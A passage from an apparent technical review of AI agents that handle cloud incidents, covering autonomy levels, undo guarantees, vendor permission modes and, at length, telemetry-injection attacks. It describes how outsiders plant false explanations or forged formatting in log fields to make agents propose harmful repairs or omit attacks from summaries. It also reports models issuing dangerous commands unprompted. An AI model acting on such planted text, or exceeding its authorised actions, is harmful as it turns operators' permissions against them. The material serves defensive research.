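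Nissist uses a language model to break the guides into small units. Each unit contains a purpose, an action, and links from the action's possible results to the purpose of the next step. In one example, an engineer reports that service A has lost its connection to service B. Nissist finds the matching unit, fills in the service names and runs a database query. The network readings for the past half hour are mostly zeros, which indicates a real fault according to the guide, so Nissist checks whether other clusters have it too. It runs the steps its execution software supports and leaves the rest to the engineer.

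Twenty engineers tested Nissist on five incidents, making half of the attempts at each incident by hand for comparison. Nissist completed 77% of the attempts at the simpler incidents without human intervention, and 53% at the harder ones. An and colleagues report that it cut the time to mitigate by more than 90% in both groups of incidents. With only five incidents, these results are weak evidence of how it would perform on others.

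Nissist's place at L4 is doubtful. An and colleagues call it semi-automated, and the action in their example is a query, which changes nothing. Their success rates imply that it sometimes finished a mitigation alone, so the label is defensible as a description of what Nissist did. The label does not mean that Nissist has an L4 system's safeguards, and Zhao and colleagues note that the study contains no analysis of rollback.

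### STRATUS and its undo guarantee

STRATUS is designed around the risk of a bad repair. It has four agents: the detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access, the mitigation agent makes changes, and the undo agent reverses those changes if they fail. Fixed program logic determines which agent runs next, rather than a conversation between models.

Chen and colleagues first define how bad a state of the system is:

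```
severity = w1 × alerts + w2 × missed service targets + w3 × unhealthy machines
```

The weights are positive, and a total outage counts as infinitely severe. The mitigation agent works in transactions, a database term for groups of steps that either all take effect or are all reversed. It records the current state, runs its commands and measures severity again. If severity is no higher than before, the change stays. Otherwise the undo agent works backwards through a list of the changes to restore the recorded state. In one example, an attempt to install a faulty program version raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

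Chen and colleagues prove that severity, measured between transactions, never exceeds its value at the start of the incident. The proof goes step by step. Reading changes nothing, a transaction that stays has not raised severity, and a reversed transaction returns the system to where it was. So no step can push severity above the starting value. They call this property transactional non-regression, and it rests on three stated assumptions:

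- only one agent can make changes at a time
- undo restores the earlier state exactly
- a transaction has a maximum length, which they set at 20 commands

The assumption that actions can be undone is the most demanding. Kubernetes stores a description of how each component should be set up, which makes many changes easy to reverse. STRATUS also blocks actions it cannot undo or replaces them with milder ones, such as moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues concede that application data and effects outside the system remain a problem. For example, if a bad repair charges a customer's card twice, restoring the old configuration will not refund the customer.

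The proof also assumes that the system doesn't change while the agents read its state. In the payment incident, memory keeps filling whatever the agents do, so severity could exceed its starting value before STRATUS had changed anything. Engineers and automatic scaling software may also be making changes, and STRATUS's lock applies only to its own agents. The severity score covers only what somebody monitors, so a change that corrupted orders without raising an alert would pass the test.

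The guarantee also does not cover what happens during a transaction. Customers would feel the rise to 30 even though the other agents never see it. This matters because STRATUS needs many attempts. Its first plan worked on only two of AIOpsLab's 13 mitigation problems. It retried at least once in more than 80% of the problems and at least five times in more than 30%. A failed attempt takes a few minutes on a test system but might cause another outage in a working shop.

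As a way of finding a repair, though, undo clearly helped. The figures are for GPT-4o:

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved, of 13 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| one attempt only | 2 | 73 s |
| retries from wherever the last attempt ended | 3 | 1,222 s |
| retries after undoing the last attempt | 9 | 812 s |

The best competing agent solved six. On ITBench, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems, but it solved eight of them by restarting components, which worked because the test's injected faults did not come back after a restart. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not work for persistent faults such as a wrong setting, and payment's cache limit is that kind of fault. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model would probably need fewer attempts, but the assumptions behind the guarantee would be no more likely to hold.

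### Narya, a narrow system with better evidence

The only E4 evidence that Zhao and colleagues found in the wider literature comes from Narya, a system without a language model. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya after 15 months of use in Microsoft's Azure cloud, where customers rent virtual machines (VMs), simulated computers that share a physical one. Narya predicts which physical machines are about to fail and tries to keep the VMs on them from being interrupted.

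It chooses from a short list of actions that engineers wrote in advance. For example, it can stop placing new VMs on the suspect machine, move the existing ones elsewhere while they run, and send the machine for repair. It can also do nothing. To learn which action is best for a given warning sign, it randomly assigns suspect machines to different actions and counts the VM interruptions that follow, including those on the machines that received the moved VMs. A machine that triggers the same warning again during the experiment gets the same action as before, so that the effects of two actions do not mix. Some experiments instead shift gradually towards whichever action is doing best, while still trying the others occasionally.

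Across nine such experiments in March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions by an estimated 26% compared with Azure's earlier fixed, automatic rules. Levy and colleagues estimate that always picking the best available action would have reduced interruptions by 35%. The monthly reduction mostly stayed between 20% and 40% from January to August. These figures do not compare Narya with human engineers.

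About one in five of Narya's warnings is false, and it misses roughly half of the failures it is meant to predict. It can still act on its own because its actions are mild and Microsoft limits them, for instance by capping how many machines in a cluster a rule can take out of service at once.

The experiments also revealed errors of human judgement. Engineers expected that a quick reboot that preserves the VMs would help with one disk fault, and some offline tests had gone well. In production, the reboot failed on all 51 machines that attempted it, because they did not meet its preconditions. An agent or an engineer could have argued persuasively for that reboot.

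Its successor at Azure became operational in 2024, according to Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*. None of this transfers directly to a language-model agent with hundreds of possible actions, because collecting enough cases of each would take far longer.

### Restart, rollback and when acting alone pays

Suppose that at 14:35 an agent can either restart the payment service or roll back its 14:00 release. A restart takes about a minute, and the agent only needs to know that payment is the service in trouble. But memory took half an hour to climb from 41% to 93%, so checkout would probably slow down again soon after 15:00. The restart also wipes the memory contents that would have shown an engineer what was filling it.

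A rollback removes the fault if the agent is right that the release caused it. If the agent is wrong, the fault continues and customers lose whatever the release improved. A rollback can do more harm if the new version stores payment records in a new format, because the old version may be unable to read them.

STRATUS's test would not distinguish the two. Severity falls after a restart, so STRATUS keeps the change, even though the cache then fills again. Waiting longer before the final check would help, and so would a rule that a restart alone never closes an incident.

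A simple calculation shows how sure an agent should be before it acts alone. Let B be what a right action saves, compared with waiting for an engineer, and H the harm that a wrong one does. If p is the chance that the action is right, acting pays on average when

```
p × B > (1 − p) × H,   which means   p > H / (B + H)
```

With invented costs in minutes of failed checkouts:

| Action | B | H | Acting alone pays if p exceeds |
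|---|---|---|---|
| restart payment, one copy at a time | 15 | 3 | 17% |
| roll back the 14:00 release | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| switch to the standby database | 40 | 360 | 90% |

An agent that is right half the time should restart payment but leave the database alone. The threshold also depends on how quickly an engineer can respond. If an engineer would approve the rollback within two minutes, acting alone saves only those two minutes, so B falls from 40 to 2 and the threshold rises to 91%. The same agent might reasonably act alone at 3 a.m., when engineers are asleep, but ask for approval during the day.

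Narya's figures fit the same pattern. About 79.5% of its warnings are correct, so acting on them does more good than harm as long as a needless action does less than about 3.9 times the harm that a justified one prevents (0.795 / 0.205). Briefly pausing a VM to move it is far less disruptive than letting it crash. This estimate is rough because a correct warning does not guarantee that the move succeeds.

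It is hard to estimate p, the chance that this change is right in this incident. An agent's average score at naming faulty services is a poor substitute, because a restart can help even when the diagnosis is wrong, and a rollback can do damage even when the diagnosis is right. Averages also obscure rare disasters, so a team that could not survive losing its payment records should forbid some actions outright, even when the calculation favours them. The best reason to build a working undo is that it lowers H and therefore the threshold.

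### What commercial products may do

The audit covers published research and excludes systems known only from marketing, so it can miss authority that companies already give their products. Vendors' documentation is a better guide to that authority.

AWS DevOps Agent investigates incidents for customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS advises customers to give the agent only the read-only permissions that an investigation needs, which makes it an L2 system. Takayama's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* (2026) reports that on 25 August 2026 the agent gained the ability to make changes. That ability is off until a customer sets up a separate role for it and switches it on, and even then an operator has to approve every change. The agent pauses and resumes only when it receives a decision to approve or reject, according to AWS's *ApprovalAction*.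 With changes switched on, the product is at L3, where the audit found no research systems.

AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) sets the upper limit on the agent's permissions. It allows every operation on every resource, except most operations in nine services that manage accounts and identities. According to AWS's user guide, which Takayama quotes, an approved change runs only if the operation is on a list that AWS maintains, and it uses temporary credentials that cover that change alone. The agent also will not delete resources such as servers and databases, even with approval.

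Takayama tried two repairs on a demonstration system. In the first, AWS blocked the agent from restoring a missing firewall rule because the operation was not on the list, although the broad policy allowed it. In the second, the agent asked for permission to add a missing network route, received it, and restored the service.

Microsoft allows its Azure SRE Agent to do more, stating that it can run any action available through Azure's command line. The agent has three modes. ReadOnly corresponds to L2. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and waits for approval, which only an administrator of the agent can give. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change without waiting for approval. Customers choose between Review and Autonomous for each incident response plan and scheduled task.

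The default matters because many customers will never change it. In early documentation, Microsoft required the user's approval for every action. A later version of Microsoft's page on these modes lists Review as the default for incident response plans, and a newer version lists Autonomous. Scheduled tasks are Autonomous by default in both versions. Microsoft elsewhere advises customers to start in Review mode, so those who want to do so should check the setting.

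A strict reading of L4 limits an agent to reversible actions that people approved in advance. Autonomous mode goes beyond this because it gives the agent access to the whole command line, which includes irreversible actions. The limits therefore have to come from the permissions that each customer grants. Zhao and colleagues instead recommend starting with a small library of reversible actions and giving the model no access to general command lines.

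## Why telemetry is an untrusted input

An agent with permission to roll back a release decides whether to do so from what it reads in telemetry, and strangers write part of that telemetry. Anyone who types a wrong username into a shop's login page adds text of their own choosing to the shop's logs. According to Pasquini and colleagues, earlier research on AIOps agents assumed that telemetry was trustworthy. The case against that assumption has four premises:

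1. Telemetry records what outsiders send, above all when a request fails.
2. The agent has to read that telemetry to do its job.
3. A language model does not reliably separate information from instructions, or a true explanation from a planted one.
4. The agent, or a person it advises, can change the system.

If all four premises hold, someone with no account or special access can influence changes that only a privileged user may make. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes telemetry as a channel "that an adversary can write to". But each premise faces a serious objection, and none holds without qualification.

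### What outsiders can write

Suppose someone tries to log in to the shop from the payment incident with a username that does not exist. The log might then contain this invented line:

```
14:29:07  WARN  login-2  user "<whatever the sender typed>" not found, client 203.0.113.9
```

When a program logs a login attempt, it supplies the time, the severity and the fixed words, but the sender supplies the username and could type a whole sentence there. Pasquini and colleagues call planting text this way telemetry injection, and they call the resulting record tainted telemetry. The attacker doesn't need to break in, because the login page and the log both work as their programmers intended.

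Failed requests are the most useful to an attacker. An engineer investigating a failure needs to know what the user asked for, so programmers log details such as the address of the missing page, the unknown username or the browser's identifying text. Shah points out in *LogJack* (2026), a test of agents that debug cloud systems, that an application's error message typically includes the user input that caused the error. He and Yu add query strings, the part of a web address that carries search terms and settings, to these examples.

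Visitors cannot write words into most telemetry, such as memory readings, version numbers and the deployment history. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) divides cloud records into fields that the provider derives, such as the source address, and fields that the client supplies, such as file names and request parameters. Only the client-supplied fields can hold a sentence written by an attacker. The paper's attacker already has stolen credentials, but the same division applies to an anonymous visitor.

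The amount of tainted telemetry also varies between systems. For every 100 automated requests, Pasquini and colleagues produced about 75 tainted records in a social network, 22 in a hotel-booking system and 5.5 in an online shop. The hotel system recorded outsiders' text only within web addresses in its traces. Codes replace spaces and some punctuation in web addresses, which garbled the planted text and made it easier for an agent to ignore.

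However, a low rate gives little protection when requests cost almost nothing to send. Outsiders' text can also reach internal services. For example, a delivery address typed at checkout might appear an hour later in the error log of a shipping service that customers can't access. The first premise is false only for a system that takes no outside input or whose records leave out everything outsiders wrote.

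### Whether the agent reads it

A planted sentence may never reach the model. Sampling may discard the record that contains it, and a table of log templates and counts would omit the username above because it is a parameter. Pasquini and colleagues saw a similar effect in their test shop, where outsiders could not write to most of the telemetry and agents were less likely to open a tainted record.

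An attacker can cause the alert that prompts an agent to investigate. In the main experiments, more than 100 failed requests in a minute triggered an alert, and the applications had no real fault. The agent was therefore investigating the attacker's requests, so their records were an obvious place to look. In one run, it checked network errors, dropped packets and memory use, then opened the web server's logs at the fifth step and found the text the attacker had planted. Most attacks also worked when the agent ran on a schedule, without an alert.

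The agent seldom needs the exact text that outsiders write. For example, it needs to know that a login failed, but rarely needs the characters that someone typed as a username. Pasquini and colleagues base their defence on this distinction.

An agent can do without much of the text that outsiders put into telemetry, but somebody has to decide which parts, because some of it helps explain faults. The clue in Anthropic's New Year's Eve errors was that the requests had exactly 22 images, which was a property of what users had sent. A parser that drops every parameter would hide a planted username, but it would also hide the payment service's missing cache limit.

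### Instructions, information and explanations

A language model receives its instructions, the alert and the results of its queries in one context window. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, a study of models that read security logs, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) argue that this makes the models vulnerable because evidence and instructions both arrive as plain text, and the model has to tell them apart. Labels can mark where each part came from, and training can teach a model to prioritize the operator's instructions, but neither guarantees that a sentence in a log will not affect what the model does next.

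Shah's control cases show that models can issue dangerous commands even without an attacker. He gave eight models permission to fix problems and showed them ten harmless records, including reports of resolved incidents that listed repairs already made. Llama 3.3 70B issued commands that Shah's software classed as dangerous in 22 of 50 trials, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in nine. The other six models did so at most twice each. The software classed commands by matching patterns, so the models may have come up with some of them rather than copying them from the reports. When Shah told the models to investigate without making repairs, none of them issued a dangerous command in these cases.

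An instruction planted in a log is often easy to recognise. Models have had a lot of training against text that tells them to ignore their earlier instructions, and such text mostly failed in both Pasquini's and Pandey's experiments. A planted explanation gives no orders, but offers a plausible cause for the errors and a matching repair. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking, since it gives the agent a shortcut to the diagnosis and repair that its task rewards. To reject the explanation, the agent has to check it against other telemetry, and Lu and colleagues found that agents often skip this kind of check in incidents that involve no attack.

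Stronger models are better at detecting out-of-place text. Repair advice does not belong in a failed-login record, and GPT-4.1 detected this more often than GPT-4o. In Shah's April 2026 tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command as written. Models released since then would probably reject most of the texts used in these experiments.

A model that notices planted text may still be influenced by it, though. Sonnet flagged the text in 115 of 160 trials but issued other dangerous commands in 31. It issued none in its 50 control trials, so the planted text probably influenced it even though it did not obey. The attackers in Pasquini's experiments also knew nothing about the agent's internal workings and did not adapt to its responses, so a patient attacker might do better. The third premise therefore holds as a claim about reliability, because nobody can yet guarantee that a good model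 will reject everything outsiders plant, even though it rejects much of it.

### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is an authorised program that someone without authority tricks into misusing its permissions. Permission checks normally miss this because they establish who is making a request and whether that party is allowed to make it, and the program is allowed.

The shop's systems would refuse an outsider's request to install an old version of the payment service with a known security hole. But if the outsider plants an explanation that blames the current version for the errors, and the agent accepts it, the request to install the old version comes from the agent. The agent has permission, so the check passes. Bilal and colleagues apply the term to operations agents because an attacker does not need to break into a tool if they can influence an agent that is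 allowed to use it. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* points out that the result looks like normal incident response that went wrong.

However, many agents cannot change anything. Most of the research systems in Zhao and colleagues' audit only advise or investigate. Shah argues that nobody can use a read-only agent to run code or gain extra permissions, whatever text it reads. Help Net Security calls read-only assistance low-risk, and both are right about direct damage.

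The person who reads the agent's report usually has more permissions than the agent. Pandey and Bhujang's model had no tools and could only label security logs, summarise them or recommend a response, but planted text still led it to leave attacks out of its summaries or advise that no action was necessary. They used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, so the kinds of error it made matter more than how often it made them. Omissions are hard for a reader to catch because nothing in the summary looks wrong.

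At least one commercial product had a weakness of this type. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes a flaw in Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for managing cloud systems. An outsider could put text in the field where a browser identifies itself, and that text affected the assistant's answer when an employee asked about the logs. According to Tenable, the employee had to click for additional details to see the full log entry. Google has since fixed the flaw, SecurityWeek reported.

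An agent can also make a false explanation more convincing by adding accurate details. In one run by Pasquini and colleagues, the agent looked up the web server's exact version and included it in its report, although the planted text had not mentioned it. An engineer who checked that detail would find it correct and might trust the rest. The researchers counted an attack as successful once the agent proposed the repair the attacker wanted, so how often engineers would approve such a repair is unknown. The fourth premise is therefore well supported for agents that act, but it is less tested, though still plausible, for those that only advise.

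### How the odds combine

For an attack to succeed, the system must record the planted text, the agent must read it and adopt its explanation, and somebody or something must carry out the repair:

```
P(harmful change) = P(recorded) × P(read) × P(adopted) × P(carried out)
```

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. With invented values of 50%, 50%, 10% and 80%, a single attempt succeeds 2% of the time. But attempts are easy to repeat, and the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that rejects a text once will probably reject it again, and a team that notices the attempts may block the sender.

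Each objection to the four premises lowers one of these factors, which makes an attack less likely, but an attack on a particular system is ruled out only if one factor is zero. A company could achieve that by keeping all outsiders' text away from the agent. It could also ensure that nobody ever acts on the agent's output, but then it would have no reason to run the agent.

Nobody knows the real values for production systems. Bilal and colleagues identify Pasquini's work as a direct test of telemetry manipulation against operations agents, and note that much of the other security evidence comes from general tool-using agents. The argument therefore supports treating outsiders' text in telemetry as hostile by default, but doesn't establish how often such attacks would succeed against a real company.

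### Related attacks

Several older attacks resemble telemetry injection but require different access and call for different defences.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry injection | the ability to send ordinary requests | the content of some fields in genuine records |
| Log forging | the same, plus a program that writes input to its log unchecked | the structure of the log, including false entries |
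| Web-page prompt injection | control of a page that the model reads | any part of that page |
| Poisoned ticket or runbook | the ability to file a ticket or edit documents | the request the agent starts from, or the procedure it follows |
| Tampering from inside | control of a machine or account in the system | potentially any record from that machine, including numbers |

In log forging, an attacker uses special characters to make one log entry look like several or to cut an entry short, usually to hide an intrusion from investigators. Programs can prevent log forging by enforcing a strict format, but that doesn't stop telemetry injection, because a username made of ordinary words doesn't break any formatting rules.

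Telemetry injection is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker steers a model through material it reads rather than through the user's request. In the best-known form, the attacker controls a whole web page and decides how long and persuasive to make it. An attacker using telemetry controls only a field or two in a record whose wording someone else set, and usually cannot see whether the text arrived.

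Pandey and Bhujang emphasise the advantages of logs for an attacker. Text is easier to deliver through a log than through a web page, because a security system records suspicious requests by design, whereas a model has to visit the page. One request can also contain both an attempted intrusion and text meant to hide it. However, a web page gives the attacker more control over what the model reads.

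Bilal and colleagues classify tickets and user-influenced log lines as untrusted inputs, and internal runbooks and incident reports as "semi-trusted". A false runbook could be more dangerous than a tainted log line because the agent is expected to look in runbooks for repairs. Editing a runbook normally requires an employee's access, but outsiders can reach the agent more directly if the company lets customers file tickets. Attackers can also plant documents that make the agent refuse to continue, which stalls the response to a real incident.

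Telemetry injection could also poison an agent's knowledge base. If the agent accepts a false cause planted by an attacker and saves the case to its memory, it may later retrieve that case as a precedent. The attacker's text would then be in the company's own records, where a filter that checks only new telemetry would miss it.

Pasquini and colleagues assume a less powerful attacker than earlier studies of manipulated telemetry did. They cite two studies of automated network defence in which the attacker already controlled part of the system and could alter records or signals. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly allows manipulation only on compromised machines. Such an attacker can do more than an outsider, but has already got past some of the defences.

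### Numbers without words

An outsider might mislead an agent without planting any text. A visitor can raise request counts, error rates and failed logins by sending more requests, but cannot make the payment service report 93% memory use when the true figure is 41%. The readings are accurate, but an agent may draw the wrong conclusion from them. In Palcuie's example, Claude recommended more servers for a cache fault, which suggests that an attacker might be able to raise a company's costs through accurate readings alone.

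Pasquini's experiments provide some indirect evidence. When the researchers replaced their planted explanations with ordinary prompt injections, the agent ignored the text in about 43% of runs and diagnosed something else, typically related to the errors the attacker's requests had caused. The application had no fault, so the errors alone were apparently enough to make the agent propose a repair for an incident the attacker had staged. However, the attacker did not choose that repair, and the experiment was not designed to separate the effect of numbers from that of words.

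*HunterAgent* (2026) provides a closer test. It presents a system that reconstructs how an intruder moved through a network. A simulated attacker who knew how the system worked added forged records of network connections, equal to 5% of a machine's daily total. Precision, the share of the system's findings that were correct, fell by 8.7 percentage points to 81.7%. Cross-checking against other kinds of telemetry reduced the damage. But this attacker could write directly into one telemetry channel, which an ordinary visitor cannot do.

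Some telemetry comes from outside the company's own machines, for example from an app on a customer's phone. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a coding agent picks software libraries by their reported success rates. The attacker in this example plants no instructions, but sends false reports of failure for safe libraries and of success for a malicious one, and the agent begins to recommend the malicious library.

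On this evidence, an attacker who distorts only numbers can probably trigger an investigation or a standard response, such as adding servers. Steering an agent towards a specific harmful repair would be harder, because the attacker cannot use numbers to tell it which software version to install. Distorted numbers may matter more alongside planted text, where they can make the symptoms fit a false explanation.

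### Ordinary flaws in agent products

Agent products can also have ordinary software vulnerabilities. Microsoft disclosed two in its Azure SRE Agent in 2026. Both are listed in CVE, a public catalogue of such vulnerabilities, with severity scores out of 10.

| | CVE-2026-32173 | CVE-2026-62830 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 2 April 2026 | 6 August 2026 |
| Flaw | improper authentication | missing authorisation |
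| Who could exploit it | anyone who could reach the service over a network | someone who already had limited access |
| Possible result | disclosure of information | higher privileges |
| Severity | 8.6 | 9.9 |

MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) places the first flaw in the agent's gateway, which handles connections to the agent but did not properly check who was connecting. An attacker could read information but not change anything. Microsoft listed the flaw as not exploited and told customers they did not need to act.

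The second flaw was a missing check on what a user was allowed to do. *CVE-2026-62830* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates it critical. Lutra Security's *Azure SRE Agent Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) indicates a high potential impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, so an attacker might have been able to alter or disrupt systems as well as read data. The Dutch government's cybersecurity centre, NCSC, reported in its advisory that Microsoft had already fixed the flaw centrally.

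Both flaws were in conventional access checks and did not depend on telemetry or on a model accepting a false explanation, so neither a more capable model nor cleaner logs would have prevented them. Microsoft could correct the code once for all its customers. Telemetry injection offers no single defect to correct, because the log records the failed request as intended, the agent reads the log as intended, and the permission check approves a request from an agent that has permission.

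## What experiments with manipulated telemetry found

Four groups of researchers have measured how often text planted in telemetry changes what a language model does. The success rates they reported range from 0% to 96%. The groups used different models, planted different texts and defined success differently, so the meaning of each rate depends on how its experiment was designed.

### False explanations in three test applications

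Pasquini and colleagues built an automated attack tool called AIOpsDoom and ran it against three demonstration applications: a social network, a hotel-booking system and an online shop. The tool inserts its text through failed requests and works without prior knowledge of the application.

In each run the attacker wanted one of three repairs: installing software from a source the attacker controlled, returning a program to a version with a known security hole, or weakening a security setting. The researchers combined these with the three applications, two agents (ReAct and Flash) and two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1). They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 runs in total, and reinstalled the application on fresh machines before every run. An attack succeeded if the agent proposed the attacker's repair within 35 steps. A separate model, o4-mini, judged whether each attack succeeded,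 and the researchers found no mistakes in its judgments of the 20 runs they checked by hand.

The attack succeeded in about 90% of runs.

| Factor | Success rates |
|---|---|
| Application | social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful repair | older version 93%, software source 88%, weaker setting 88% |
| Agent | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |

Flash, which has the agent reflect on past failures, was hardly safer than the plain ReAct loop. Even Flash with GPT-4.1 proposed the harmful repair in 82.2% of runs. In 15 more runs, this combination ran without an alert, as it would in a scheduled check, and the attack still succeeded 11 times. Of the three harmful repairs, the attack succeeded most often with a rollback to an older version, probably because rollbacks are so common in real incidents.

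The planted texts paired a false cause with a matching repair, a technique called adversarial reward-hacking. The attacker's own failed requests set off the alert, so the attacker can write a cause that fits the errors the agent is investigating. The agent then has little reason to keep looking, because it already has an explanation that matches the alert and a repair to go with it.

To test whether the explanation mattered, the researchers kept the harmful repair but replaced the explanation with ten ordinary injection phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. They used the easiest target (the social network, with ReAct and GPT-4o) and switched off the external safety filters that GPT-4o supports. None of these attacks worked, and in 53.6% of runs the agent recognised the text as malicious and proposed countermeasures. Ten phrases tried three times each should make 30 runs,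 but the published percentages fit 28. With so few runs, the true success rate could be as high as about 10%, which is still far below the rate for planted explanations.

The attacker's task was easier because the applications had no real fault. In a real incident, such as the payment service running out of memory, the agent would also see evidence of the true cause, and nobody has measured how often it would still accept a false explanation.

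Agents often added true internal details to the attacker's diagnosis, such as the server version in one false report. Pasquini and colleagues warn that these details could make an engineer or a second model reviewing the repair more likely to approve it, but they did not test either kind of review.

### Why the application mattered most

Success rates varied more between applications than between models, agents or repairs. The researchers also sorted the failed attacks by cause, so readers can calculate how often the text reached the model and how often the model then adopted it.

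| Application | Runs | Text reached the model | Model then proposed the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social network | 60 | 59 | 58 (98%) |
| Online shop | 60 | 56 | 55 (98%) |
| Hotel booking | 60 | 56 | 47 (84%) |

In four of the five failed attacks on the shop, the text never reached the model, which is consistent with outsiders being unable to write to a large share of the shop's telemetry. In the hotel system, the text usually reached the model but was garbled by URL encoding. The agent ignored it or gave it little weight in six runs, and recognised an attack in three. An application's exposure therefore depends on where and in what form it records outsiders' text. Its developers usually made those choices long before anyone installed an agent.

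Across all three applications, the agent recognised the attack in only four of the 20 cases where the attack failed. In the other 16, the agent either did not receive the attacker's text or was not persuaded by it.

These counts do not quite match the success rates in the same paper. Thirteen failures in 60 hotel runs imply a success rate of 78%, not the reported 82%, and 20 failures in 180 runs overall imply 89%, not 90%. The reported rates would fit 11 hotel failures and 18 in total. The hotel system is the hardest target under either set of figures.

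### Eight models and the same 32 texts

Shah designed LogJack to compare models. In April 2026 he placed 32 attack texts and ten harmless ones in real cloud records, including application logs, error reports and software build output. He then gave eight models tools for reading the records and issuing commands. The test software intercepted every command, so none took effect. Shah tested each model on each attack text five times, for 160 trials per model.

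Each attack text recommended a particular command. Shah's main measure is how often a model's first dangerous command matched the recommended command word for word. A second measure counts any dangerous command. In the main trials, the prompt allowed the model to investigate and fix problems.

| Model | Planted command, word for word | Any dangerous command | Any dangerous command, harmless records | Noticed the attack |
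|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% | 72% |

Counting only word-for-word copies of the planted command makes some models look safer than they were. Kimi copied it in only 11.9% of trials but issued some dangerous command in 42.5%, compared with none when the records were harmless. It may have treated the false problem as real and written its own command to fix it.

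A text's wording could decide the outcome. In all five trials of each, GPT-4o resisted a text that obviously tried to override its instructions but obeyed one that cited a made-up procedure number. Devstral's stated reason for running a planted command was that the logs documented the solution. Six of the 32 texts tried to make the agent run the attacker's own code. Six models issued a command to do so at least once, but neither Claude model did.

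Shah repeated the trials with one sentence added to the prompt, telling the models to report findings and make no repairs. Llama's word-for-word rate fell to 30.0% and Gemini's to 1.9%, and no other model exceeded 0.6%. The added sentence nearly removed the danger for most of these models, although they still had the tools and Llama often used them. A third prompt told the models to carry out fixes directly. It raised GPT-4o's count on the code-running texts from 22 to 28 of 30 trials but lowered Llama's from 29 to 19, so a prompt's effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another.

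Shah describes these results as an upper bound because many real agents have narrower tools. That is fair for the damage an agent can do, but an attacker who adapted the wording to each model might well succeed more often than the 32 fixed texts did.

### Noticing an attack and resisting it

How often a model noticed the attacks did not reliably predict how often it ran the planted command. GPT-4o noticed them in 9% of trials and Devstral in 10%, but GPT-4o ran the command more than three times as often. Opus noticed more attacks than Sonnet but sometimes ran the command, which Sonnet never did.

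The totals do not show whether either model ever noticed an attack and still issued dangerous commands in the same trial. Sonnet's 31 trials with dangerous commands could all be among the 45 in which it failed to notice the attack. Likewise, Opus's 25 trials with dangerous commands could all be among the 32 in which it failed to notice.

One of Gemini's responses shows this directly. The model identified a text as suspicious and removed a web address that would have sent data to the attacker, but it still issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting in a live system. It treated the attack as a valid fix with one bad part. A model can also reject a planted command entirely and still treat the problem reported with it as real. If its task is to fix problems, it will then look for another fix.

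Comparison with the harmless records suggests that the attacks influenced Sonnet. Opus issued dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless records (18%) than on attack texts (15.6%), so its overall rate is no evidence that the attacks made it more dangerous. However, the 14 trials in which Opus copied the planted command are clear evidence that the attacks influenced it. The comparison is rough because there were only ten harmless records, and they described different problems from the attack texts.

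### Suppressed warnings

An attacker may also want an agent to do nothing. Pandey and Bhujang tested this kind of attack on GPT-4o mini, which acted as a security analyst. They generated 200 artificial log entries for each condition and planted text in the 120 that recorded attacks, such as attempts to break into a database. The model had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. An injection counted as successful if the model called the attack harmless, left it out, played it down or advised no action.

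They tried four kinds of text on each task. With a basic prompt and no defences, the success rates were:

| Planted text | Label | Summary | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| order to ignore earlier instructions | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| false claim to speak for the security team | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| forged formatting, such as a fake end to the log | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| order made to look like encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% |

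The trials in the last row serve as a control. The model never dismissed an attack in them, so the high rates in other rows are unlikely to reflect a general inability to recognise attacks.

Summaries were the most vulnerable because the model selects what to mention and how serious to make it sound. In one case the model described an obvious database attack in the log as routine traffic. With forged formatting, 96% of the summaries omitted the attack, softened it or concluded that nobody needed to act, but none contained an explicit "benign" label. A program that searched for that label would have missed them.

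Stricter prompts and a fixed choice of outputs reduced the attacks' average success rate over all tasks and texts from 26.6% to 11.8%, but forged formatting still worked on 38% of summaries.

The experiment also included a simple program that imitated a language model's decisions, using success rates from earlier research. It predicted that direct orders would suppress 92% of warnings in the labelling task, but the real model suppressed none. Evidence about prompt injection, including these results, goes out of date quickly. The results also come from one small model and artificial logs, which lack the cut-off lines and odd formatting of real logs. Those irregularities could help or hinder an attacker.

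### Blocked requests in firewall logs

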